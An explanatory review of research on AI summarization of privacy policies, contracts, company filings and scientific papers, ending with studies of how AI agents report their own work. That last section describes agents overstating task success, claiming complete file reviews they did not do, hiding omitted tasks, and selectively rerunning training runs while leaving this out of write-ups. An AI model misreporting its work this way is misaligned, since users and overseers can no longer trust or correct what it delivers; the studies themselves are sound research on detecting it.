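In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026) compared GPT-5's reading of whole privacy policies with their own. They examined 100 shopping sites that operate in Saudi Arabia, where a new data protection law came into full force in 2024. Ninety-one of the sites had a privacy policy, most often in Arabic, and the policies averaged 1,943 words. For each policy, the researchers and GPT-5 checked whether it told users four things: how long the company keeps their data, that they can have it destroyed, that they can get a copy of it, and how to complain.

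GPT-5's answers about how long data are kept matched the researchers' answers for 96 percent of the policies. The figure was 92 percent for destruction, 81 percent for complaints and 58 percent for copies. Overall, 298 of the 364 answers (82 percent) matched. The researchers then reread the policies to find out why the other 66 differed.

Almost half of the disagreements came from the wording of one question, which asked about copies and, following the law, included the phrase "in a readable and clear format." The researchers accepted any policy that offered a copy, while GPT-5 rejected 31 that did not mention the format. A lawyer might agree with GPT-5's answers, but they would mislead a shopper who only wanted to know whether copies were available, unless the shopper also read the reasoning GPT-5 gave.

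In 20 cases, GPT-5 gave a more generous answer than the researchers did. Some of its answers relied on European concepts that do not fit Saudi law, where a right of access to data does not include a right to a copy. In two others, it treated the option to unsubscribe from marketing as a way to file complaints. Alashwali and Alhuzali classify only two of the 66 disagreements as model errors, both cases where GPT-5 mistook contact details in the page's footer for part of the policy. That count is low because they put the overly generous answers in a separate category, but those answers could still mislead users.

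Four disagreements turned out to be human errors. The researchers had overlooked statements in a policy of 5,930 words, in one that split its text among 26 folding menus, and in one that put the information under an unhelpful heading. One policy let users have their details removed if they did not agree with changes to it. The researchers recorded this as a general right to deletion, while GPT-5's answer included the condition. GPT-4 lost this kind of condition in the Netflix clause, and a precise question probably helped GPT-5 to keep it.

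### Altered contracts

Models do much worse when the question is vague. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice subtle flaws in contracts. They used a language model to introduce ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural faults and inconsistencies into real contracts from two public collections. Some flaws conflict with another part of the same contract and others with the law. The benchmark contains about 7,500 altered contracts with nearly 24,000 flaws. Three specialists in language processing checked a sample of the flaws and accepted 98.6 percent as meaningful contradictions.

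In the simplest task, four models received altered and original contracts and answered yes or no to whether each contained a discrepancy. In one collection, roughly half of the documents were originals, so random guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4o-mini was right in 32 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the type of flaw, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 46 to 55 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized at least 90 percent of the altered contracts, but it was right in at most 50 percent of cases because it answered yes to almost everything. Its scores for one type of omission imply that it also reported a discrepancy in about 95 percent of the originals.

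The test may explain part of this. Real contracts often contain ambiguities and drafting mistakes before anyone alters them, so a "yes" for an original is not necessarily wrong. But Roy Choudhury and colleagues also asked the models to locate and explain the flaws, and found that they often missed subtle ones and had even more trouble justifying their answers legally. Two of the four models were from Google's low-cost Flash line and another was a "mini" version, so the findings apply better to cheap services than to the strongest models. Asking "Is anything wrong with this contract?" is of little use to a consumer, because a model that always answers yes flags every flawed contract without helping the reader find the bad clause.

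### Silent documents

A contract can also hurt someone because of what it leaves out. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino, in which the lack of a waiver for consequential damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contract's fee. An accurate summary of that contract could cover every clause without mentioning the missing waiver.

*A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) tested whether three models could tell if a contract covered a scenario, denied it or did not address it. The test paired 58 scenarios with 10 contracts. The three models were all correct on 49 percent of the 580 pairs, and at least two were correct on 84 percent. The models frequently treated a contract's silence as a denial. Someone who relied on such an answer might abandon a claim that the contract had not ruled out.

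Models can also add things that a policy doesn't say. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, asked GPT-4o four questions about the privacy policy of the IEEE, an association of engineers. Asked whether users could opt out of data collection, GPT-4o answered yes and noted that they could edit their profiles and unsubscribe from messages. The policy offers both, but it doesn't mention opting out of collection. When Dewri asked why the IEEE collected each of 18 types of data, the model gave plausible reasons for collecting emergency contacts and locations, although the policy gives none.

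The other two answers were incomplete. When asked what information the IEEE might share with third parties, GPT-4o answered in general terms and left out specifics such as credit card data, usage statistics and conference registrations. When asked whether the IEEE would erase a user's data under the GDPR, it began with "yes" and omitted the legal exceptions. The policy has only 2,807 words, so its length can't explain the omissions.

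Small changes to the questions led to better answers. When Dewri told the model to read each paragraph carefully and list the data items, it named more of them, though still not all. Adding "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question about erasure produced a paragraph on the exceptions, so the model evidently had that information. When asked for purposes "explicitly stated in the policy", the model reported that some data had no stated purpose. Four questions about one policy cannot establish how common such errors are, but they show that the awareness problem extends to the wording of a question.

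*No More Trade-Offs* cites research showing that many privacy policies do not explain which data a company uses for which purpose, or who receives the data. In the Saudi sample, 54 percent of the policies gave no period for keeping data and no way of determining one. A summarizer cannot supply this information, but a good summary would include a note that it is missing.

### Compared with reading, and with not reading

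Perfect accuracy is too strict a standard, since people also misread contracts and even experts disagree about privacy policies. Before Alashwali and Alhuzali discussed their answers, they agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-5's kappa with their final, corrected answers was 0.69. The comparisons differ slightly, but they suggest that the model agreed with the experts' final answers about as closely as the experts had at first agreed with each other.

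Ordinary readers may do worse than a model. Alashwali and Alhuzali cite an experiment by Mori and colleagues on Japanese privacy policies, in which models answered 85.2 percent of the questions correctly and people 63 percent. The models had a particular advantage with technical terms. Similarly, in the insurance study by Schwarcz and colleagues, showing homeowners the actual wording sometimes made their answers less accurate.

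People also seem to understand more with a model's help. In *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (2024), 100 participants either read privacy policies directly or used an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini, which explained a policy without requiring them to know what to ask. Those with the assistant understood the policies better, found the task less demanding and were more confident. The added confidence helps only when the assistant is right. Some newer tools, such as *TermSight* (2025), make checking easier by linking each one-sentence summary to the original text.

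Most consumers, however, would otherwise read nothing, as Bakos and colleagues found with software licences. Arbel and Becher therefore compare their smart readers with an unread contract and conclude that the models of 2023 were already useful for everyday transactions where nobody would hire a lawyer. Their case is strong on coverage, because consumers can learn about far more of Spotify's 11 traps from a version that includes most of them than from a page they never open.

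That benefit depends on people reading the shorter version. The contracts that Arbel and Becher's models simplified still took about six minutes to read, seven times as long as participants in the first NameDrop experiment spent on the terms of service. *No More Trade-Offs. GPT and Fully Informative Privacy Policies* (2024) cites evidence that earlier attempts to simplify privacy policies had almost no effect on what consumers understood. A much shorter summary would attract more readers but would have to leave out more.

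A wrong summary can also leave someone worse off than no summary. A Netflix customer who had never seen the terms might ask for a refund, which the law in some places would require Netflix to pay. Reading GPT-4's summary would give that customer a reason not to ask.

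## Does a summary of a company filing support the same decision as the filing?

A summary often supports a different decision from the filing. In the most direct test so far, language models acting as investors judged both the full text and a 20-bullet summary of it. The two judgements differed for about 32 percent of quarterly reports and 25 percent of earnings calls, the conference calls in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. When the same models read the full text a second time, they changed their judgement in only 6 or 7 percent of cases.

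Researchers who study contract summaries have to judge which clauses matter. But investors read filings to make a decision, so researchers can check whether the summary leads to the same decision as the full text. If it doesn't, that is a decision flip, which can happen even when every sentence in the summary is true.

### A favourable result and its withdrawal

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), in *Bloated Disclosures*, produced the best-known evidence in favour of AI summaries for investors. They used ChatGPT to shorten corporate disclosures to about a quarter of their original length. They measured the tone of each text by counting words and compared it with the movement of the company's share price. The summaries' tone explained the price movements better than the originals' tone did. Summarizing also made positive documents more positive and negative documents more negative. They concluded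 that many disclosures are bloated, and that bloat goes with less efficient share prices and a wider gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors.

A version of the paper posted in March 2025 carried a warning that the data, methods and conclusions were under review, and Nikolaev withdrew the paper from the preprint site arXiv in October 2025. The withdrawal doesn't prove the findings false, but it leaves them without support, so they aren't safe to rely on until someone repeats the work.

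Other research supports the narrower claim that models can pick up a tone that matters to the market. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a model classified earnings calls as positive or negative about the company's future value. These classifications were strongly associated with share returns around the date of the call. But the model read the transcripts themselves, so the result doesn't show that a summary is as good as its source.

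Tone is also one of the easier things to measure. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different developers score managers' answers on 1,946 earnings calls. The models ranked the calls similarly by tone, with an average correlation of 0.85. Across all 13 qualities they scored, including uncertainty, political risk and specificity, the average was only 0.52. A summary could preserve the tone of a call and still lose most of what the managers said about a particular risk.

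Even if the *Bloated Disclosures* result were sound, it would not show whether a summary supports the same decisions as the filing. Suppose 100 companies report good results with various caveats, and 80 of their share prices rise. Summaries that drop every caveat will sound positive about all 100 companies and match the market in 80 cases. The caveats matter most to people who own shares in the other 20. Exaggerating the tone may help a summarizer do well on average, but it misleads these investors. Ko, Gao and Leung (2026), in *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?*, also found that AI summaries of earnings calls can make individual analysts more efficient without necessarily narrowing the information gap across the market.

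### Measuring a decision flip

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues directly tested whether a summary supports the same decision as the full text. They collected 300 quarterly reports and 297 earnings-call transcripts from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms. From each report they used management's discussion and analysis, the section in which managers explain the results. GPT-5.4-mini, a small and cheap model, compressed each text into 20 bullets, about 4 percent of its original length.

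Two other small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investor. They read either the full text or the summary and estimated the probabilities that the share's return over the next quarter would be "bear" (a loss of more than 5 percent), "bull" (a gain of more than 5 percent) or "neutral" (anything in between). Lee and colleagues instructed them to use only the text, not prior knowledge of the company. Each model judged each text three times, and the researchers averaged the probabilities and took the most probable outcome as the decision.

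They measured change in two ways. The flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary and the full text lead to different decisions. Total variation distance measures how far the probabilities move, even when the decision stays the same. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities, and ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal).

One of their cases was an earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. Managers described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity too unsettled to quantify. They also warned that problems in older helicopter and missile programmes could continue despite the charges already taken on them. GPT-5.4-mini wrote that munitions and Golden Dome were the main new upside, and omitted the warning about the older programmes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash included both that warning and the uncertainty about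 Golden Dome. Gemini made a neutral decision after reading the transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but a bullish one after reading GPT-5.4-mini's.

The following invented probabilities show how such a flip would appear in the two measures.

| Text | Bear | Neutral | Bull | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Neutral |
| Summary without the caveats | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | Bull |
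| Absolute change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Flip |

The changes add up to 0.40, so the total variation distance is 0.20. An investor who buys only on a bull decision would buy after reading the summary but not after reading the transcript.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If the transcript gives probabilities of 0.46 for neutral and 0.44 for bull, a summary that swaps them produces a flip with a distance of only 0.02. If neutral instead drops from 0.90 to 0.50 and bull rises from 0.05 to 0.45, the distance is 0.40 but there is no flip. An investor who sizes a purchase by confidence would care a great deal about that second change.

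### How often decisions flipped

When the summary prompt was a plain request for the 20 most material facts, 31.5 percent of decisions flipped for the quarterly reports and 24.9 percent for the calls. Some of these flips would have happened without summarizing, because a model can give different answers to the same text. Lee and colleagues measured this by having the models read the originals again, which changed the decision for 7.0 percent of the reports and 5.7 percent of the calls. Subtracting these rates as a rough allowance for noise leaves about 24 percentage points for the reports and 19 for the calls.

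The average total variation distance was also higher with a summary than on rereading, rising from 0.050 to 0.153 for the reports and from 0.041 to 0.128 for the calls. So the flips did not come only from small shifts in close decisions.

Lee and colleagues varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets on a subset of 150 documents. As the limit rose, the probabilities moved closer to those for the full text, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate.

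The plain request may have produced worse summaries than an ordinary one would, because it required each bullet to contain exactly one fact or figure. If a filing says that revenue rose 12 percent, mostly from a one-time sale, a model following that rule has to use a second bullet for the caveat or drop it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a short summary would usually allow both in one sentence.

The investors in this experiment were also models. A human analyst who sees a profit figure without last year's might look up the missing figure, or might distrust a summary with no bad news. Other people might accept the summary more readily than a model would. The flip rates therefore aren't estimates of the share of human investors who would change their minds. They apply more directly to automated systems in which one model writes the summary and another acts on it.

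### Missing context

Lee and colleagues suspected decontextualization, the loss of caveats and comparisons. To check, they had a model break each source into single facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main investment signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts affect how to read a headline fact, for example by giving a comparison, a cause or a limitation. The third group is boilerplate.

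Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9 percent of the facts in their summaries. That is about two bullets out of 20, where a proportional summary would have five. The loss was smaller for the earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit within 20 bullets.

To test whether the missing context caused the flips, Lee and colleagues took summaries that had flipped a decision, added omitted facts back and had the model decide again. For quarterly reports, restoring context facts brought back the original decision in 37 percent of the flips, compared with 16 to 19 percent for adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. For the calls, the figures were 33 percent with context and 19 to 27 percent with the other facts.

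Adding almost any text reverses some decisions, so the effect of context has to be compared with that of boilerplate. The difference is about 20 percentage points for the reports and much smaller for the calls. More than 60 percent of the flips remained after the context was restored, so missing caveats are only part of the explanation. A model did the sorting, under instructions that defined context partly as a fact whose removal would change how an investor reads a headline. The test therefore shows that facts a model classifies as important do matter more than others, which is useful evidence but weaker than independent proof.

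### Better instructions and rival summaries

If missing context causes flips, asking for context should reduce them. Lee and colleagues wrote a second prompt that kept the 20-bullet limit but asked for the comparisons and caveats needed to interpret each point. In it, they also told the model that another model would use the bullets to make a bear, neutral or bull judgement, and asked it to preserve the source's direction and confidence.

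They also tried combining two models. In one version, a model merged two plain summaries. In another, an AI agent compared two context-rich summaries from different models with the source. It searched the filing for points on which the summaries disagreed and opened short passages around them, making at least four checks. It then chose the summary with less exaggeration, using coverage to decide close cases. The agent could not edit the summary it chose, because in early trials its edits tended to break up the context that the summaries had preserved.

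| Method | Flips, quarterly reports | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain request | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summarize in chunks | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Ask for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Merge two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Audit two context-rich summaries | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Asking for context lowered the flip rate for the quarterly reports by about ten percentage points, at almost no extra cost. For the calls, the drop was under three points and could be due to chance. The audit had the lowest flip rates, but its advantage over asking for context alone could also be due to chance. Most of the improvement for the reports therefore came from a better prompt, which any chatbot user could write. But the prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of asking for context from the effect of naming the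 decision.

Someone summarizing a filing to vote on directors' pay would need a different prompt from someone deciding whether to buy the shares. The prompt that worked here was written for one known decision, so its success is weak evidence of how well a summary that a company or website offers to everyone would work.

Even with the audit, about one decision in five flipped, roughly three times the rereading rate. The worst results came from programs that shorten a text only by deleting words that carry little information. One of them, LLMLingua, flipped half the decisions for the reports and 60 percent for the calls.

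Lee and colleagues also tried the audit in a commercial product that forecasts share prices for institutional investors. This let them check the forecasts against actual returns in the next quarter instead of relying on a model's opinion. They measured forecast quality by the correlation between shares' predicted and actual return rankings. The correlation was 8.3 percent higher with audited summaries than with the original filings, and 23.8 percent higher than with plain summaries. These figures imply that it was about 12 percent lower with plain summaries than with the full filings.

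The finding is encouraging because it suggests that a good summary can work better than the document it came from. But Lee and colleagues report only relative changes, and a very weak correlation would still be very weak after an 8 percent improvement. The system also returns to the original filing when its audit cannot resolve a conflict between the decision based on the summary and the one based on the filing. It has to process the whole filing to detect such a conflict, so it is more suitable for a firm that reuses each summary many times than for a person who wants to read one report.

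### When a full reading gives a risk no weight

The flip rate uses the decision based on the full text as its standard, which assumes that a model reading the whole filing gives each fact a reasonable weight. Liu and Liu tested that assumption in August 2026, in what they call a very preliminary draft, and found that it often fails in long documents.

They started with the annual reports of 12 US companies and wrote one risk disclosure for each. In a typical disclosure, the company was close to breaking a covenant, which is a promise to a lender to keep some financial measure within a limit. They condensed each report to a short version containing the disclosure and made five otherwise identical versions with a neutral paragraph in its place. The disclosure's influence is the model's judgement with the disclosure minus its average judgement with the neutral paragraphs. If a model gives a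 33 percent probability of recommending "sell" with the disclosure and an average of 30 percent without it, the influence is 3 percentage points.

Liu and Liu then lengthened the documents from 2,000 tokens to as many as 128,000 by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. A perfectly rational investor would ignore this padding, so the disclosure's influence should stay the same. In separate runs, they asked the model what the filing disclosed about the risk, to check whether it could still find the paragraph.

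The table shows results for two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the small open Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger commercial Qwen3.8-Max. The points for the two models are not comparable because Liu and Liu measured influence on a different output for each. For Qwen3.5-9B they used the probability of "sell", and for Qwen3.8-Max they used the estimated probability that the filing company would default within a year.

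| Measure | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B: influence on "sell", in points | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B: disclosures found when asked | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max: influence on default risk, in points | 6.06 | 3.79 | 4.59 | 3.15 |
| Qwen3.8-Max: completeness of answers when asked | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

At 32,000 tokens and above, the risk disclosure affected the small model's recommendation no more than an irrelevant paragraph did, although the model could still report the amounts whenever asked. In the terms Blankespoor and deHaan use for the costs of reading, acquisition still worked but integration had failed. A user who tested the model by asking about the covenant would get a correct answer and probably assume the recommendation took the covenant into account.

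Models from two other families showed the same pattern, though the effect persisted longer in more capable ones. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, influence fell from 10.5 points to 3.4, which is still a clear effect. In Qwen3.8-Max, it fell by about half, but with only 12 companies the decline could be chance. These results are a reason to test a given model at the length of a real filing, but they don't establish that every model fails there, since the strongest models of late 2026 may do better still.

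The severity of a risk also affected the small model's advice less in long documents. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each risk, ranging from nearly harmless to near default. In short documents, the worst version raised the probability of "sell" by 23 percentage points more than the mildest. At 128,000 tokens the difference was only 4 points, although the model still put 79 percent of pairs in the right order. An investor using it would learn that a looming default is worse than a minor lawsuit, but not how much worse.

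Invented paragraphs could behave differently from real ones, so Liu and Liu also took 20 annual reports and replaced a real disclosure in each with neutral text. When the 27-billion-parameter model read only an excerpt of about 2,000 tokens, the real disclosure shifted its judgement by an average of 3.7 points. This result is uncertain because the margin of error just includes zero, but the effect was clearer, at 4.2 points, for the 16 disclosures that were plainly bad news. When the model read the complete report, the effect was zero, even though the model found all 20 disclosures when asked.

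A company could therefore weaken a disclosure by surrounding it with more text, even when the reader is a machine. Placing the paragraph far from the investor's question seems to matter less. In documents of 8,000 tokens, moving it from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made no measurable difference for the small model. Keeping it 1,000 tokens away and lengthening the document to 32,000 tokens reduced its influence by 0.8 points. Dyer and colleagues found that annual reports have grown mostly because of new rules and boilerplate, and this growth could dilute a warning unintentionally.

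### Putting the risk back into the decision

Liu and Liu tested whether shortening a document first would keep its length from weakening a disclosure. They had the small model summarize the document in chunks, then decide from its notes alone. The disclosure had no influence at any document length. Even at 2,000 tokens, the notes omitted it in all 24 tests. The model had copied facts such as revenue, expenses and cash from the start of the text until it reached the length limit for notes, often in the middle of a sentence. When Liu and Liu inserted their disclosures into 12 complete annual reports, none appeared in the notes.

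A higher limit might have preserved some of them. Lee and colleagues found chunking about as good as a single pass for quarterly reports, though worse for earnings calls. The two studies also measure different things. A summary can lead to the same overall decision as the filing because the main results are clear, but it can still omit a covenant that would matter greatly if the company came close to breaking it.

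Asking the model about the specific risk, placing its answer just before the investment question, and keeping the full filing available increased the disclosure's effect on the investment judgement. At 128,000 tokens, the disclosure moved the judgement by 8.5 points with this method, compared with 0.4 points in an ordinary reading, and the effect was in the expected direction for all 12 companies. On the 12 complete annual reports, the effect rose from roughly zero to 4.3 points.

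The form of the reminder mattered a lot. An exact copy of the original paragraph in the same place moved the judgement by only 1.3 points, which is within the noise. A short, structured statement of the amounts and their status worked, and it worked equally well whether the model or the researchers wrote it. In a separate test with Qwen3.8-Max, longer reasoning did not restore the influence in long documents and reduced it in short ones.

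But the targeted question may have overcorrected. In the 2,000-token documents, it raised the disclosure's influence from 3.2 points to 12.6, even though the model had never lost track of the paragraph at that length. Liu and Liu have no independent measure of how much a covenant near its limit should influence an investor, so they can show that the method restores the disclosure's influence, but not that the amount is right. Whoever chooses the question could give one risk too much weight and leave another unnoticed.

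The investor also has to know which risk to ask about. A fixed list of questions about covenants, lawsuits, large customers and guarantees would cover the usual dangers. FutureSearch's *How to Summarize Earnings Releases with AI Without Missing What Matters* reports that models picked up interesting-looking information and missed boring details. To identify the details that mattered, it compared AI summaries of earnings releases from all S&P 500 companies with high-quality forecasts. Such a comparison can help build the list by showing what is usually important, but an unusual risk at a single company would barely show up in the data.

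### Errors that repeat across filings

When an investor compares hundreds of companies, mistakes in the summaries cancel out only if they are random. If a summarizer regularly leaves out pension obligations, every company with large pension debts will look safer than it is, and a ranking based on the summaries will place those companies too high. Adding more filings won't help, because each new summary will have the same gap.

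In "LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error", revised in July 2026, William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal distinguish omission from injection, where the model adds content that the source does not contain. In *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text*, LeCompte had four models summarize the risk sections of annual reports and the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2024. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, all well behind the current leading models.

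A summary can add a claim that is true but not in the filing. For example, a model trained on later news may mention that a company settled a lawsuit when summarizing a report written before the settlement. The reader would then think the filing contained information that nobody had at the time.

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026), an investment practitioner compared AI-written memos with their sources and found claims about later events presented as established facts, figures taken from the wrong row of a table of company forecasts, and operating cash flow treated as the same thing as free cash flow. Free cash flow is what remains of operating cash flow after the company has paid for equipment and buildings, so a company can have plenty of operating cash flow and no free cash flow. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) also found models reading the wrong row of the right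 table, and warns that such an error in a fluent answer can reverse the investment implication.

Lee and colleagues compared plain summaries by four models and found that some made decisions too bearish and others too bullish. Two models' summaries of the same document led to the same decision only about 75 percent of the time. An investor who always uses one model would not notice its bias, because it isn't visible in a single summary.

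Some disagreement between AI investors remains even without summaries. In the study by Boustanifar and Mansouri, the models read the same full answers and followed the same instructions but still gave different scores. The models agreed on some differences between calls, but these accounted for only about a third of the variation in scores. Pairs of models agreed no more often when both stated high confidence. Newer and stronger models disagreed less, but their scores still differed substantially.

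Averaging the scores of all seven models produced reliable rankings of calls for 10 of the 13 qualities, but reliable scores for only five. Using several models can therefore help an investor decide which of two companies sounds riskier, but it can still leave unclear how risky either one is. Averaging also can't recover facts that all the models overlook, and companies have a reason to learn which facts those are. Bradford Levy, a University of Chicago professor quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings*, already runs a class exercise on wording disclosures so that models respond favourably.

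## How well do models summarize technical work, including their own?

Models often overgeneralize narrow research findings, and AI agents often report more work than they did. Readers have more trouble catching the agents' errors. A contract or company filing exists independently of its summary, but an agent produces both the work and the report, and people often read only the report.

### Scientific papers

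Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested 10 models on papers from leading science and medical journals. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 based on abstracts and 600 on full articles. They called a conclusion generalized if it described a result as true of a whole category of people or things, reported a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

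One of the papers reported a trial of dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. It concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion, and how many of the models' summaries of them did. For the last column, Peters and Chin-Yee added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

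| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across all the models that received it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may bring it about, but they did not test this. The request also didn't specify anything the summary had to keep. Lee and colleagues had more success with company filings when they asked for caveats and comparisons. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a similarly specific rule that summaries report results in the past tense. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent, but many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

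People exaggerate research too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with human experts. They took 100 medical articles that specialists had summarized for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for clinicians, and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize the same articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. The specialists' summaries did not differ reliably from the articles in how often they generalized.

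Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that abstracts are an unusually cautious standard. Researchers write abstracts to be brief and defensible, and draw broader conclusions in their discussion sections. A summary may need to generalize somewhat to explain what a result means, as readers expect. The count also doesn't separate exaggerations from reasonable inferences.

This is a fair objection to some of the cases. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Most readers would have drawn that conclusion anyway. But the objection explains less of the difference from Journal Watch, whose writers also had to make articles useful to busy readers and did so without broadening the claims. It also doesn't excuse the dulaglutide summary, which a doctor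 could take as a reason to prescribe the drug for much longer than the trial lasted. The percentages are best read as the share of summaries that went beyond the paper's wording, an unknown number of which would mislead someone.

The results are also old. When Grawitch tried the same prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reliably produce the generalizations. One article is too few to show that newer models have solved the problem.

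### When the author writes the summary

An AI agent is a model that can run commands, edit files and work on a task for hours. It usually finishes with a short report of what it did. The software keeps a transcript of every command, but the transcript can be very long, and people delegate work partly to avoid following each step.

Someone who doubts a summary of the alarm contract can check it against the contract itself, which the seller wrote. An agent's user has no comparable independent account of the agent's work. If the agent misunderstood a test result, the same misunderstanding can shape its code, notes and report, and all three will be consistent.

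In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports by coding agents from recordings of real conversations with software developers and compared each report with the record of the work. In 162 reports, or 37 percent, at least one claim contradicted the record or went further than it could support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the share of reports with a false claim is probably lower.

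The researchers also examined 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Sixty-nine percent overstated the success of the task. In one case, a developer reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said this ensured they would exist. It had made the edit it described, but the developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. Developers needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a problem of this kind. The sample includes only errors that developers noticed, and unchallenged errors could be of a different kind.

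Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of incomplete work in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They had 12 models review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit into the models' context windows, and the researchers asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. They then checked the transcripts to see which files the agents had opened, leniently counting a file as covered if the agent had read even one line found only in that file.

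Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. The table shows, for some of the models, what the reports on incomplete reviews disclosed.

| Model | Runs covering every file | Incomplete: gap admitted | Incomplete: gap not mentioned | Incomplete: full review claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
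| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but its reports were about as misleading as Claude Fable 5's because they usually omitted the gap. This omission is truthful concealment, which a check for only false claims would miss.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed the defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. An agent can't report defects in files it hasn't read, and the false claim also removes the user's main reason to look again. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents, copies of a model that each do part of the job, increased coverage, but most reports on the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

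Reports of failure seem more trustworthy than reports of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. In one of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks on which the delivered version had become worse.

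### Research reports

Research gives an agent more room to mislead, because a reader has to judge whether a result is new, why it occurred and how much it matters. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for training time, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

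The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns in the transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention its own.

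Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed from earlier work. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out these facts. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. It searched the code for the method's name while working but did not name the method in its write-up.

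An honest report can also fail its readers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers on a leading conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

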